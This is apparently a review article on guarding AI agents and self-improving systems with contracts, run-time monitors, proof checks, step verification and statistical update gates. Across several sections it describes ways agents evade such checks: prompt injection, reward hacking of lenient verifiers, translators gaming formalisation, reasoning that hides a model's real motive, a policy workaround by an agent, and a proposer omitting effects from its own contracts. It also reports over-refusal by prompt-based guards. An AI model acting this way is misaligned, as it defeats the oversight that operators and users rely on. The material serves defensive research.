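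He and colleagues tested Soteria with four models on 207 tasks in airline service, retail service and office work such as editing files. They counted a task as a success only if the agent finished it without breaking a rule. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 52.0% of airline tasks without a guard and 88.0% with Soteria. In retail, its success rate rose from 46.5% to 90.4%. On office tasks, it rose only from 11.6% to 18.6%. The unguarded model finished 30.2% of the office tasks if runs that broke a rule are included.

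Soteria recorded no violations with any model. Without a guard, GPT-5.4-mini broke at least one rule in 36% of airline tasks. He and colleagues also added Soteria's components one at a time on the airline tasks:

| Configuration | GPT-5.4-mini: success | GPT-5.4-mini: violations | Gemini 3 Flash: success | Gemini 3 Flash: violations |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Unverified plan | 44% | 13 | 32% | 27 |
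| With verification | 46% | 10 | 32% | 24 |
| With reusable sub-plans | 50% | 12 | 38% | 22 |
| With run-time monitor | 60% | 0 | 62% | 0 |

Verifying the plan removed few violations, and the monitor removed the rest. The model executing a verified plan can still depart from it. The sub-plans, which are verified procedures for common jobs such as refunds, mainly made planning easier. With them, 65 of 68 plans passed verification, compared with 38 of 60 without them.

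The count of zero violations is weaker evidence than it seems, because He and colleagues counted violations using the same formulas that the monitor enforces. The success rates are better evidence, since the benchmarks measure whether the agent completed the task. But Soteria's advantage in success rate over a simpler monitor is sometimes uncertain. In five repeated airline runs with GPT-5.4-mini and only three planning retries, Soteria averaged 50.8% and a rule-based monitor called AgentSpec averaged 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals.

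Planning also costs money. An airline task with Opus 4.6 cost about 32 cents without a guard and 80 cents with Soteria, because Soteria makes a new plan each time the customer replies. On the office tasks, which need only one plan, the cost fell from 97 cents to 43. The median planning delay ranged from 0.4 to 2.7 seconds per turn, depending on the model.

### Separating the agent's duties from the environment's

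Agents depend on information they do not control. For example, a company's authorisation service might set refund limits that the agent must stay within. If the service supplies no valid limit, the agent cannot do its job properly, but it is not at fault. Xiao and colleagues' contracts therefore have an assumption A, about the environment, and a guarantee G, about the agent. The environment includes tool results, user input and permissions, while the agent controls which tools it calls, with what arguments and how often.

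The agent satisfies the contract if A → G is true, meaning the guarantee holds whenever the assumption does. But A → G is also true when A is false, so this condition alone would let the agent pay any refund while the authorisation service was down. ContrAgent prevents this by blocking at the first event that permanently breaks either the assumption or the guarantee. It reports a broken guarantee if the agent proposes a refund of 50 dollars when the limit is 42, and a broken assumption if the service fails. In a self-improving system, this distinction could stop a proposer from rewriting the agent when the fault is in the service.

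Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on SOPBench, a benchmark in which agents must follow written procedures. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash and 40 tasks in each of seven areas, including banking and healthcare. The procedures permitted some tasks and required the agent to refuse others.

| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Median extra time per task |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
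| No procedure given | 91% | 32% | – |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

The prompt and the second model both made the agent refuse too much, and longer procedures made this worse. On tasks with ten or more constraints, agents with the procedure in their prompt completed only 18% of permitted work. ContrAgent completed at least 77% at every length.

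The team then replaced the agent's model with a weaker one, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The prompt now blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, while the contracts still blocked 98%. This is encouraging for systems that replace their own models, because the contracts sit outside the model and keep working as long as the new one uses the same tools. But the test didn't include a stronger successor, which may be better at finding harmful actions that the rules don't cover.

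When Xiao and colleagues replayed recorded SOPBench runs from 23 models, their contracts caught about 75% of the unsafe runs overall, but only 54.7% of those from Gemini 2.5 Flash. They attribute the missed runs to missing rules, not to errors in reading the calls. The contracts wrongly flagged under 1% of safe runs for 19 of the 23 models. Two of the three researchers are also affiliated with Sponsio Labs, whose open-source software was the starting point for ContrAgent, so an independent test would be useful.

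Contracts also gave partial protection against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads. In a replay of recorded attacks on GPT-4o, the contracts blocked calls to recipients that came from untrusted text and were not part of the task. The share of successful attacks fell from 47.7% to 11.1%, the contracts stopped the agent from completing one harmless task, and each check took 0.16 milliseconds. However, the contracts took each task's legitimate recipients partly from the benchmark's reference solutions, which a deployed gate would not have. Across all the models in this test, most attacks that the contracts missed involved no malicious tool call. For example, a gate on tool calls cannot stop an attacker who persuades an agent to put false information in its reply.

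### A proof for every call

The run-time gates described so far compute whether a call is allowed themselves, so they can enforce only conditions that a program can evaluate quickly. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) instead requires the agent to attach a proof to every call. A program called the Airlock works out what the agent must prove, checks the proof, and runs the tool only if the proof is valid.

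Each tool comes with a model D, which lists every state the system might pass through during the call. If C is the contract's constraint, the agent must prove two things for an input i and a starting state s:

- The model lists at least one state: ∃ s′ D(i, s, s′)
- Every listed state satisfies the constraint: ∀ s′ (D(i, s, s′) → C(s′))

The agent may not be able to see the whole state, so the proof must hold for every compliant starting state that fits what the agent can see.

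Suppose the agent has spent 80 of an allowed 100 and the bank may add a fee of up to 3. A payment of 17 would bring the total to between 97 and 100, so the agent can prove it is safe. A payment of 18 could bring the total to 101, so no proof exists and the call does not run, even if the actual fee would have been zero.

Adding a precondition restricts the tool's model without changing the tool's code. If Pre is the precondition, the restricted model is

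D_new(i, s, s′) = Pre(i, s) and D(i, s, s′)

If the precondition is amount ≥ 0 and the agent requests a payment of −50, the precondition is false and the restricted model lists no states. The second statement is then trivially true, because no state can break the constraint. The agent must therefore also prove the first statement, which is false here, so the Airlock refuses the call. The same method can control when an agent gets paid. In one example, a travel agency's agent can collect its fee only after proving that it has booked every night and obtained the visa.

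Some conditions can't be written as a formula, such as the family's requirement in the travel example that the hotel be good. Both parties therefore agree in advance on an "expert", a particular AI model with a fixed prompt, to rate hotels from photos and reviews. The contract requires a rating of at least 7. The agency earns a commission from Hotel Belvedere, but the expert rates it 5. The agent asks again and gets the same recorded answer, so it books another hotel, which the expert rated 8.

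Recording the expert's answer matters because model outputs vary, so an agent could otherwise keep asking until it got a passing score. If a poor hotel had a 10% chance of scoring 7 or more on each attempt, an agent that could ask 20 times would have a 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%, chance of getting at least one passing score. The proof shows only that the recorded number is at least 7, not that the rating is correct. If fake reviews misled the expert into rating a poor hotel 7 or higher, the booking would still pass with a valid proof. The expert is therefore a proxy, like any other learned judge, but an error in its rating does not weaken the separate limits on spending or on who may receive the family's passport.

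Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the constraint holds from the start of the contract until it closes, even if the agent is malicious. The theorem assumes that the proof checker is sound, that the models cover everything the tools can do, that the Airlock's own control routine starts and keeps the system within the constraint, and that the Airlock runs as designed. None of these assumptions is about the agent, so replacing it with a successor would not weaken the theorem. The contributions they list are mainly theorems and a version of them in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, rather than success rates or costs on benchmarks. This makes the approach hard to compare with Soteria or ContrAgent in practice, and its practical value depends heavily on how often agents can find the proofs they need.

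### Two payments at the same time

Even a correct precondition can fail if two calls overlap. Suppose the agent has spent 80 and sends two payments of 15 in parallel. Either payment alone would stay within the spending limit, but together they exceed it.

| Moment | Payment A | Payment B | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---:|
| 1 | Reads 80, finds 80 + 15 = 95, passes | | 80 |
| 2 | | Reads 80, finds 80 + 15 = 95, passes | 80 |
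| 3 | Pays 15 | | 95 |
| 4 | | Pays 15 | 110 |

If each payment writes the total it calculated, the counter shows 95 and the invariant seems to hold. If each adds 15 to the counter's current value, the counter correctly shows 110, but the money is already gone. The two checks and two payments can happen in six possible orders. Four end with 110 spent, and only the two in which one payment finishes before the other is checked are safe.

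The proof that the payment operation preserves the budget assumed that nothing else would change the counter between the check and the payment. To make this true, the gate must treat reading, checking, paying and recording as one indivisible step. Programmers usually do this with a lock, which only one payment can hold at a time. Payment A takes the lock, pays and records 95. Payment B then reads 95 and stops, because 95 + 15 = 110 would exceed the budget.

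Holding a lock while a slow bank responds would delay every other payment. The gate can instead reserve the money first. In one indivisible step, it checks that

spent + reserved + amount ≤ 100

and adds the amount to the reserved total. It can then release the lock and contact the bank. After a confirmation, it moves the amount from reserved to spent in one step. If the bank's reply is missing or unclear, the money stays reserved until someone finds out what happened, which also solves the earlier problem of the lost confirmation number.

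The Airlock runs one call at a time and numbers each view of the state it shows the agent. Each proof refers to one of these views, and the Airlock rejects the request if another call has run since that view. Both payments could arrive with valid proofs based on a total of 80. Once the first payment runs, the second payment's proof is out of date, and the agent cannot find a new one because that payment would bring the total to 110.

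ToolGate's published algorithm also runs tools one at a time, so calls within a single run cannot overlap. But two agents with separate records could still overspend a shared account. The lock or reservation has to cover every agent and program that can draw on the account.

### Who writes the contracts?

Language models now write the first drafts of many of these conditions. He and colleagues had a model translate policy documents and tool descriptions into formulas, then checked the formulas by hand and went through the policies clause by clause to look for gaps. The three benchmarks needed 98 formulas, and each set took a few hours. The team also corrected some formulas and added missing ones while auditing the results, so human review before the tests had not found all the mistakes.

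Xiao and colleagues limit what the model can get wrong by having it produce only the structure of a formula, with blanks that an ordinary program fills from a fixed list of conditions. The system then translates the formula back into English for a person to review. It also checks for conflicts between rules, such as one that requires a confirmation immediately after a transfer and another that requires a log entry at the same point. This check cannot find a missing rule, because a set of contracts with no spending limit can still be consistent.

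Contracts can also come from recorded failures. When the team derived rules from prompt-injection attacks, the success rate of those attacks on GPT-4o fell to 0.79%. But they tested the rules on the same attacks, so the result is only weak evidence that the rules would stop new ones.

The choice of rules can greatly change the results. In a test of customer-service agents by Xiao and colleagues, Claude 3.7 never completed a task in all four attempts without breaking a rule, mainly because almost every successful run broke a rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, the rates for the three areas rose from zero to 59%, 26% and 19%. A violation rate therefore means little unless the reader knows which rules it includes and how much harm breaking them would do.

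Rules can also miss the purpose of a policy. In one of He and colleagues' unguarded runs, a customer wanted to cancel a flight. The agent upgraded the ticket to business class, which the policy allows customers to cancel, and then cancelled it. The benchmark gave the run full credit, but He and colleagues call this a workaround that the policy does not permit. Soteria would have blocked the run, but only because the agent never checked whether any of the flights had already been flown. An agent that upgraded the ticket, looked up the reservation again and ran that check would satisfy both of Soteria's formulas for cancellations, and the formulas for modifications allow cabin changes. Closing the loophole would require a rule about the cabin the customer originally booked.

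A self-improving agent that changes its tools may also need new contracts for them. A gate can refuse any tool without a contract. But if the proposer writes both the tool and its contract, it can omit one of the tool's effects from the contract, and the gate will then approve calls without checking for that effect.

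## Can reasoning steps be checked in the same way?

Once someone has written a reasoning step in logic, a program can check it much as it checks a payment. Translating the model's sentences into logic is harder.

### Turning sentences into formulas

A step gate splits a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before its answer, into steps. It then uses autoformalisation, usually done by a language model, to translate each step from ordinary language into formal logic. The gate tests whether each resulting statement follows from the premises accepted so far. Later steps can build on a statement that passes. If a statement fails, the gate can halt or have the model write a new step.

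Solvers and proof assistants can both do the logical part. A solver takes a set of formulas and works out whether they can all be true at once. To test whether a conclusion follows, the gate gives the solver the premises and the negation of the conclusion. If these can't all be true, the conclusion must hold whenever the premises do. A proof assistant, such as Lean, checks a proof that a person or another program has found. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) describes proof assistants as built around a small kernel that checks every step mechanically.

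A solver and a proof search can both leave a reasoning step undecided. The solver may run out of time, and failing to find a proof doesn't show that the statement is false.

### A refund after 41 days

Suppose a shop gives refunds within 30 days of purchase. A customer bought a lamp 41 days ago, and the model concludes that a refund is due. The translator produces two premises and a conclusion:

- Premise: refund_due ↔ days ≤ 30
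- Premise: days = 41
- Conclusion: refund_due

The symbol ↔ means "if and only if". The solver first tests the premises together with "not refund_due" and finds that all three can be true at once, so the conclusion doesn't follow. It then tests the premises together with refund_due. The rule requires days ≤ 30, but days is 41, so the conclusion contradicts the premises and the gate stops the model before it can pay the refund.

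The double arrow matters because days ≤ 30 → refund_due would cover only purchases within 30 days and leave later ones undecided. The solver would then find the conclusion unsupported, but not contradictory. A system that looked for an extra premise to support the conclusion might produce "the shop makes exceptions for loyal customers".

Now suppose the translator reads "30 days" as business days. Any 41 consecutive days contain 29 or 30 weekdays, and public holidays can only lower that number. If it is 29, the premises become:

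- Premise: refund_due ↔ business_days ≤ 30
- Premise: business_days = 29

The conclusion refund_due now follows, so the gate lets it through. The solver has made no mistake, but the shop pays a refund that its policy doesn't allow.

### Logging errors and stopping at them

*VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) applies this procedure to logic puzzles, biomedical questions and tax law. When a step neither follows from the premises nor contradicts them, VeriCoT uses a language model to supply a missing premise from the question, a source document or common sense. In the paper's example, one step states that Charlie, born in 2005, is at most 18 years old in 2023. VeriCoT adds the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year, and the solver confirms the step.

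Feng and colleagues write that the solver would find a contradiction if the step had said "at most 15". With their translation, it wouldn't, because the premise only sets an upper limit of 18, and an age of 14 satisfies both statements. The step would be classified as unsupported, like the refund under the one-way arrow.

VeriCoT logs errors and continues to the end of the chain. The table shows how often whole chains passed with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The last column is calculated from the other figures.

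| Test | Chains that passed | Correct answers, all chains | Correct answers, passed | Correct answers, failed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ProofWriter (logic puzzles) | 45.2% | 75.8% | 94.1% | 61% |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 25.3% | 81.4% | 84.3% | 80% |
| SARA (tax law) | 15.2% | 80.0% | 87.0% | 79% |

On the logic puzzles, passing the check was a strong sign that the answer was right. On tax law, a gate that halted at every failure would have refused about 85% of the questions, even though the model had answered nearly four in five of those correctly. Some refusals would still be justified, because a model can reach a correct answer through bad reasoning.

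When Feng and colleagues showed the model its errors and asked it to revise, the share of chains that passed on ProofWriter rose from 45.2% to 60.1%, but the share of correct answers fell slightly, from 75.8% to 74.1%. On the other two tests, the share of correct answers rose by about a point. Revision did much more to help the model write arguments that passed than to help it find the right answer.

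Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LogicTrack*, built a system that stops at the failed step. For each step, the model states the premises it uses, any background assumptions and the conclusion. LogicTrack then computes

score = λ × fidelity + (1 − λ) × validity

Fidelity is 1 if the premises are consistent, come from the problem and rest on acceptable assumptions, and 0 otherwise. A language model judges the assumptions. Validity is 1 if the solver confirms the step, 0 if it refutes the step or cannot parse the translation, and a value in between if it cannot decide. The weight λ sets how much each part counts. If the score or the running average falls below a threshold, LogicTrack discards the step, gives the model a brief description of the error, and resumes from the last accepted step.

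Stopping early prevents later steps from building on a bad one. But undecided steps receive partial credit, so some may pass, depending on the threshold. A strict gate would halt on all undecided steps, including some valid ones that the solver couldn't handle.

Across eight benchmarks, LogicTrack raised GPT-4o-mini's average accuracy from 70.7% to 78.5%, but the results varied widely. On ProofWriter, accuracy rose from 54% to 80%. On LogiQA, a test of logical reading comprehension, the share of steps that failed verification fell from 46% to 16%, but accuracy also fell, from 62% to 55%, so reasoning that passes more checks can still lead to worse answers.

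### How much reasoning can be formalised?

Mathematics should be the easiest case, because its steps are already close to formal statements. *Safe* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) translated each step of a model's solution into a Lean theorem and used an automated prover to search for a proof. Of 43,652 steps, 30,809 became valid Lean statements, which is 70.6%, although the paper reports 72.2%. The rest included steps that needed no check, such as summaries, and steps that are hard to express in Lean, such as some geometry.

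The prover found proofs for 25,017 of the statements, which is 81% of those formalised and 57% of all steps. A proof did not guarantee that the theorem matched the original sentence. A language model judge rated 80.9% of the formal statements as good matches and 18.6% as poor ones.

*Typed Chain-of-Thought* (2025) instead treats each step as a small program with a type, a label for what it takes in and what it produces. An argument passes if the types connect all the way from the premises to the conclusion. Only 40–60% of the reasoning could be typed completely, and the paper attributes this limit partly to unstated steps and leaps of common sense. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, accuracy rose from 19.6% to 69.8% with relaxed certification and to 54.3% with strict certification. The 19.6% baseline is surprisingly low, since the four models in the Safe experiments solved about 80%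 to 95% of these problems without verification.

Arguments about updates would probably be harder to formalise. A proposer might write, "This prompt will make the agent more careful with customers' data." A program can check whether the new code encrypts a file, but nobody has a formal definition of "careful". A gate that ignores such sentences leaves the weakest part of the argument unchecked, while one that halts on them will block many arguments, including good ones.

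### Process reward models

A process reward model avoids translation by learning to score steps directly. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes one way to label the training data, used by Math-Shepherd. A model writes several continuations from a step, and the step's label is the fraction that reach the known answer. If six of eight do, the label is 0.75.

The label measures the chance of success from that point, not whether the step is valid. A false step can score well if the model usually notices the mistake and recovers, and a valid step can score badly if it leads into a calculation the model tends to get wrong. The score is therefore a proxy for validity, and *VeriGate* (2026) warns that models that score steps can be biased, poorly calibrated and open to reward hacking. By contrast, *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) proposes checks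 that a program computes from each operation's declared type, so no model has to predict whether a step is good.

Learned scores can still be more useful for choosing answers. In the Safe experiments, Liu and colleagues had each model write five solutions and used different methods to pick one. These are the results for Llama 3.1 on MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems:

| Method of choosing | Correct answers |
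|---|---:|
| One solution, no choice | 49.1% |
| Most common answer | 50.5% |
| Formal checks alone | 55.1% |
| Best process reward model | 58.1% |
| Formal checks and process reward model together | 60.0% |
| Perfect choice among the five | 70.8% |

With all four models, the process reward model beat the formal checks on this test, and the combination beat both. The formal method also relied on a small neural network, trained to turn the results of the checks into a score, because a failed proof was a noisy signal. Of the steps without a proof, 40.4% still belonged to solutions with the right answer, compared with 56.7% of proved steps. The formal checks also needed roughly four to eight times as many model calls as a process reward model.

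Part of the gain came from combining two scores. Pairing the process reward model with a model that scores whole solutions gave 59.6% on the same test, almost as much as adding the formal checks did. With another reasoning model, DeepSeek-Math, the formal checks had a clearer advantage, 52.4% against 50.1%.

Training against a proxy puts much more pressure on it than picking the best of five answers does. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) compared process verifiers with an exact checker on problems about simple permission rules. Models learned to exploit verifiers that erred towards approval, while verifiers that erred towards rejection only weakened the training. A verifier's overall accuracy did not predict which would happen. This suggests that designers should check whether a verifier errs towards approval or rejection, as well as how often it errs. The largest model trained had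 only 4 billion parameters, so larger models may behave differently.

### Translators that repair mistakes

Translation errors are especially dangerous when they turn a false step into a provable statement, as "business days" did. *FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. The researchers took 12,784 steps from maths solutions that people had judged free of errors, then used a language model to change each step slightly so that it should be wrong. A faithful translation of the altered step would be a false statement.

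Four small models trained to write Lean often turned a false step into a provable statement, which Cornish and colleagues call silent correction. One example comes from a version of the test that altered steps by fixed text rules. The original step assumed 3ˣ = 5 and contained the number 45, which was changed to 51. In translating the altered step, a model called Kimina declared x a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and any claim can be proved from an impossible premise, so the false claim became provable.

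Among the four specialised translators, Goedel was the best at preserving correct steps but also had the highest rate of silent correction on the three harder sets of problems. Cornish and colleagues think this is a likely side effect of training translators to produce correct Lean. Four larger general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, silently corrected fewer steps.

A translator might also distort a premise to get a proof. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) found that this was rare when one model wrote the translation and proof together. When the two jobs were separate, GPT-5 invented axioms during the proof, and comparing the two stages could expose them. DeepSeek-R1 mistranslated premises, and a language model acting as judge could not detect the errors.

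Several checks can reduce these errors. Testing whether the premises are consistent, as LogicTrack does, would catch the impossible equation 3ˣ = 5 but not the refund error, because the business-day premises are consistent. *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026) describes another check, which translates the formula back into English and then into logic again, and uses a solver to test whether the two formulas are equivalent. This might catch the refund error, unless the translator had named its variable "days". The English translation would then be "within 30 days", even though the variable's value counted business days.

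The best way to reduce unfaithful translation is to have the language model translate less. A person can check the formula for the refund policy once, and ordinary code can compute the number of days from the purchase date. The model then translates only its conclusion, and the gate works almost like a tool contract. This approach suits fixed policies, but it can't cover arguments that introduce new ideas at every step.

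### Valid steps from false premises

Suppose the shop's record wrongly dates the purchase to 14 days ago. The conclusion that a refund is due still follows logically, and no solver can find the error, because finding it requires knowing the actual purchase date.

A formal check does at least make the premises explicit. VeriCoT labels each premise with its source and can use a language model to judge whether the source supports it. On tax law, the model accepted 93.5% of the premises taken from the text and 83.9% of those from common sense. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that VeriCoT cannot guarantee its premises are true.

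A stricter gate could accept premises only from trusted records. People would then check a short list of sources instead of every argument, but fewer arguments would pass. When Feng and colleagues stopped VeriCoT from generating premises, the share of tax-law chains that passed fell from 15.2% to 0.6%. A few trusted facts are probably enough for checking refunds, but a gate this strict would block almost all open-ended research.

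### Reasons the model did not write down

The steps a model writes may not be the computation that produced its answer. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops*, summarise several earlier studies. When researchers biased a prompt towards a wrong answer, models wrote justifications for that answer without mentioning the bias. When researchers cut short or corrupted the written reasoning, models often gave the same answer anyway. For some types of hint, reasoning models mentioned the real cause of their answer in as few as 25% of cases. A gate that checks written steps can therefore approve an argument that did not affect the model's answer.

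For a single action, it may not matter what led the model to choose it. If the customer bought the lamp 12 days ago and the shop gives refunds within 30 days, a refund is due whatever the model's reasons for offering it. Mathematicians likewise accept a valid proof without knowing how its author found it. The gate only has to make sure the action matches the conclusion it checked, so that the model can't prove that one customer is owed a refund and then pay another.

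This reply is much weaker when people read the reasoning to find out what a model is trying to do. A proposer could give a valid argument that an update makes the code faster and leave out another effect that was its actual reason for choosing the update. Checking every line of the argument would not reveal the omission. A step gate can therefore support a check on the update itself but can't replace that check.

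### What happens to rejected steps

Halting stops a bad step from affecting the current answer, but the step can still affect later answers if the system stores it. LogicTrack adds only accepted conclusions to the set of facts that later steps can use. VeriCoT's algorithm, as printed, logs an unsupported step as an error but still adds it to the established facts, so later steps can pass by relying on it. The chain still fails, but a system that saved those facts to memory would carry the error into its next task.

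Another possible precaution is to keep rejected reasoning out of training data. Feng and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, on reasoning chains written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On ProofWriter, the model answered 51.1% of questions correctly after training on verified chains, compared with 47.3% after training on randomly chosen ones. On BioASQ, the gain was about one percentage point. They attribute the improvement to the larger share of correct answers among verified chains. The trained model's own reasoning was no more likely to pass verification. Its pass rate stayed at 22.9% on BioASQ and fell from 24.6% to 23.2% on ProofWriter.

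They then trained the model on pairs of chains to prefer the one that had passed over the one that had failed. The pass rate rose to 26.8% on BioASQ and 27.8% on ProofWriter, while accuracy hardly changed. Rejected chains were useful as long as the training marked them as rejected.

Hu and colleagues found something similar with individual steps. They built about 6,000 training examples in which a rejected step is followed by a special marker for going back and then a verified correction. On every benchmark, a model trained on these examples had more of its steps verified than one trained on data without the rejected steps. *Pushing the Boundaries of Natural Reasoning* (2026) reports that training with formal checks between steps worked better than training on ordinary-language reasoning alone.

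Training did not replace the solver. Hu and colleagues measured accuracy by weighting each correct answer by the share of its steps that passed. For Llama 3.1 8B, this score was 32.1% at the start, 39.2% after training, and 47.2% when the solver checked each of the original model's steps. Plain accuracy was higher after training (68.1%) than with the solver (56.8%).

These results support keeping rejected steps, labelled as mistakes and stored apart from accepted facts. But a model trained on a gate's verdicts could learn to write faulty steps that pass because the translator misreads them. None of these experiments followed a model through enough rounds of training to show whether this happens.

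## How can a change to the agent be checked before it takes effect?

Since an update affects everything the agent does afterwards, the strictest gate requires the proposer to prove that the new version will always obey the rules.

### Proofs that travel with the code

In 1997 George Necula published a method called proof-carrying code, which lets a computer safely run a program from an untrusted source. The receiver sets a safety policy, for example that a program may read only its own part of the memory. The supplier sends the program with a proof that it follows the policy. The receiver's computer uses the program and the policy to work out which statement needs proving, then checks that the attached proof proves it.

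The supplier has to find a proof, which is harder than the receiver's job of checking it. Similarly, factoring 8,051 by hand takes a while, but checking that 83 × 97 equals 8,051 is quick. If a program contains a loop, the supplier must find an invariant for it, which is much harder than checking a given one.

With the payment agent, the proposer would send the new code pay′ together with a proof that it keeps to the budget. The gate has to derive the statement to be proved from the code, because a proposer that supplied its own statement could attach a valid proof about some other program. Deriving the statement also protects against tampering. If someone alters pay′ afterwards, the statement changes too, and the old proof fails unless it also covers the altered code.

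This works for changes to the scaffold, but not for changes to the model's weights. A gate for weight updates must either leave the weights out of the proof or rely on something weaker than a proof.

### How a proof can survive new weights

Banerjee, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SEVerA*, leave the weights out. In their system, an agent is an ordinary program that calls one or more models. The user supplies a precondition and a postcondition that the program must satisfy on every valid input, together with a score that it should raise. The program can call a model only through a wrapper, which has three parts:

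- a contract for the model's output
- a rejection sampler, which asks the model for up to five outputs and returns the first one that meets the contract
- a fallback, a simple program without a model, which Dafny has proved to meet the contract

Suppose the payment agent has spent 80 of its budget of 100 and queries a model for the next payment amount. The contract requires 0 ≤ amount ≤ 20. The model returns 30, so the wrapper rejects the answer, sends the model the condition that failed and queries it again. After five failures, the fallback returns 0.

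Any amount the wrapper returns has either passed the check or come from the fallback, so it always meets the contract. This guarantee doesn't depend on the weights, so it holds before and after training, even if training ruins the model.

SEVerA builds an agent in four stages. In the ideation stage, a language model called the planner proposes wrapped model calls and writes a contract, a prompt and a fallback for each. In the search stage, the planner writes a program that uses these calls. In the verification stage, Dafny tries to prove that the program meets the user's specification, using only the calls' contracts. If the proof fails, the planner receives the program paths that caused the failure and tries again. In the learning stage, training adjusts the weights to raise the score and to make the models meet their contracts more often, so the fallbacks run less often. After up to ten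 rounds, SEVerA returns the verified agent with the highest score.

One of Banerjee and colleagues' examples is to recover the formula √(1.23x) from noisy data. The user knows that for x ≥ 1 the curve never falls below √x, and that between 0 and 1 it never falls below x^0.8. The planner first tries the line ax + b, where small neural networks choose a and b between 0 and 1. Dafny can't verify this program, since a = b = 0 would give a flat line at zero. The planner then tries

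a·x^d, with 1 ≤ a ≤ 1.5 and 0.5 ≤ d ≤ 0.8

For x ≥ 1, x^d is at least x^0.5 because d is at least 0.5. For x between 0 and 1, x^d is at least x^0.8 because d is at most 0.8. Multiplying by a cannot lower the result, because a is at least 1. The specification therefore holds for every permitted a and d, so training can use any of these values. Training produces a = 1.11 and d = 0.503, which is very close to the true formula.

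The planner itself writes the contracts for the model calls. Trusting them unchecked would be dangerous, so the wrapper enforces each contract while the agent runs. If a contract is too weak, Dafny cannot complete the proof of the whole program, so weakening a contract does not help the planner.

### What SEVerA achieved and what it trusts

Banerjee and colleagues tested SEVerA on three kinds of language-model task. In HumanEvalDafny and DafnyBench, the agent must add the annotations that Dafny needs to verify a program, without altering the program. In GSM-Symbolic, it must write formulas that solve school maths problems, and in τ²-bench it handles simulated customer service. The agents used Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the Dafny tasks and Qwen3-8B, a small open model, for the rest. The table gives the share of tasks completed correctly.

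| Test | Best earlier method | SEVerA without constraints | SEVerA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| HumanEvalDafny | 86.9% | 84.8% | 97.0% |
| DafnyBench | 81.6% | 79.2% | 89.1% |
| GSM-Symbolic | 44.7% | – | 66.0% |
| τ²-bench, retail | 42.2% | 49.4% | 53.6% |
| τ²-bench, airline | 39.4% | 44.7% | 52.6% |

SEVerA had no constraint violations in these tests. Without constraints, it broke the airline's rules in 25.5% of conversations. As with Soteria, the same checkers enforced the rules and counted the violations, so SEVerA's higher scores are more informative than its lack of violations. Banerjee and colleagues think the specification helps by removing poor programs early and steering the planner towards better ones.

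Some of the tests were small. The airline result is 20 successes in 38 tasks, about two tasks better than the 47.3% Agent-C had reported with the much stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Few of the experiments changed any weights, because Claude's weights are not public and training on long customer-service conversations would have cost too much. On GSM-Symbolic, training raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 53.2% to 66.0% with no violations. This is the best evidence that the method works as intended when a language model's weights change.

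SEVerA's trusted base includes the user's specification, the checkers that decide whether an output meets it, a list of assumed facts about library functions, Dafny, and the program that translates the verified code into Python, which the agent runs in. If the refund checker has a gap, a verified agent can issue refunds that the policy forbids. The contract also has to be something a program can check from a single output, such as "pay at most 20" but not "give good advice".

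### A statistical test in place of a proof

When no one can write such a contract, the gate can require evidence instead. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof required by Schmidhuber's Gödel machine with a statistical test, which must show that the new version has a higher average score than the current one on a fixed measure.

Drug trials often accept a 5% risk of a false positive. If 100 worthless updates are each tested at that risk, and the errors are independent, the chance of accepting at least one is 99.4%. Wu and colleagues therefore set an error budget for the whole run. With a budget of 0.05, the chance of ever accepting an update that brings no improvement is at most 5%.

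Each test receives a share of the budget. One way to divide it gives test number n the share

0.05 × 6/(π²n²)

Test number n gets a share of the 5% limit on false acceptances equal to 0.05 × 6/(π²n²), which is 0.0304 for the first test, 0.0076 for the second and 0.000304 for the tenth. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6, so the shares add up to 0.05 even if the tests never end. The chance of at least one false acceptance cannot exceed the sum of the chances for the separate tests, so it stays within 5%. A failed test also uses up its share, and restarting the system must not reset the count.

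The test can work like a series of bets. It starts with a stake of 1 and gives both versions the same randomly chosen task. If only the new version succeeds, the stake grows by, say, 20%. If only the incumbent succeeds, it shrinks by 20%, and otherwise it stays the same. The gate accepts the update once the stake reaches 1/α, where α is the test's share of the budget. If the new version is no better, the stake doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The first test requires a stake of about 33, which takes 20 wins without a loss. The tenth test's share is a hundred times smaller, so it requires a stake of about 3,290, which takes 45 wins.

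The gate requires each update to be a real improvement because small losses can add up. If each update is allowed to lose one point of accuracy, ten approved updates can lose ten points. Jean Feng, Scott Emerson and Noah Simon call this bio-creep in a 2021 study of medical software, which Wu and colleagues cite.

### How the error budget performed

Wu and colleagues first tested their gate on a program that calculates integrals and can change its own settings. They ran it 2,000 times, with 40 rounds of proposals in each run. At the looser of two accuracy requirements, 76.5% of runs accepted at least one harmful change when the only test was a quick check on eight tasks. With the error budget, none did, and the final success rate rose from 75.8% to 77.7%, but the gate needed 8.9 times as many evaluations. At the stricter requirement, the quick check made no errors either, so the extra evaluations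 had no benefit.

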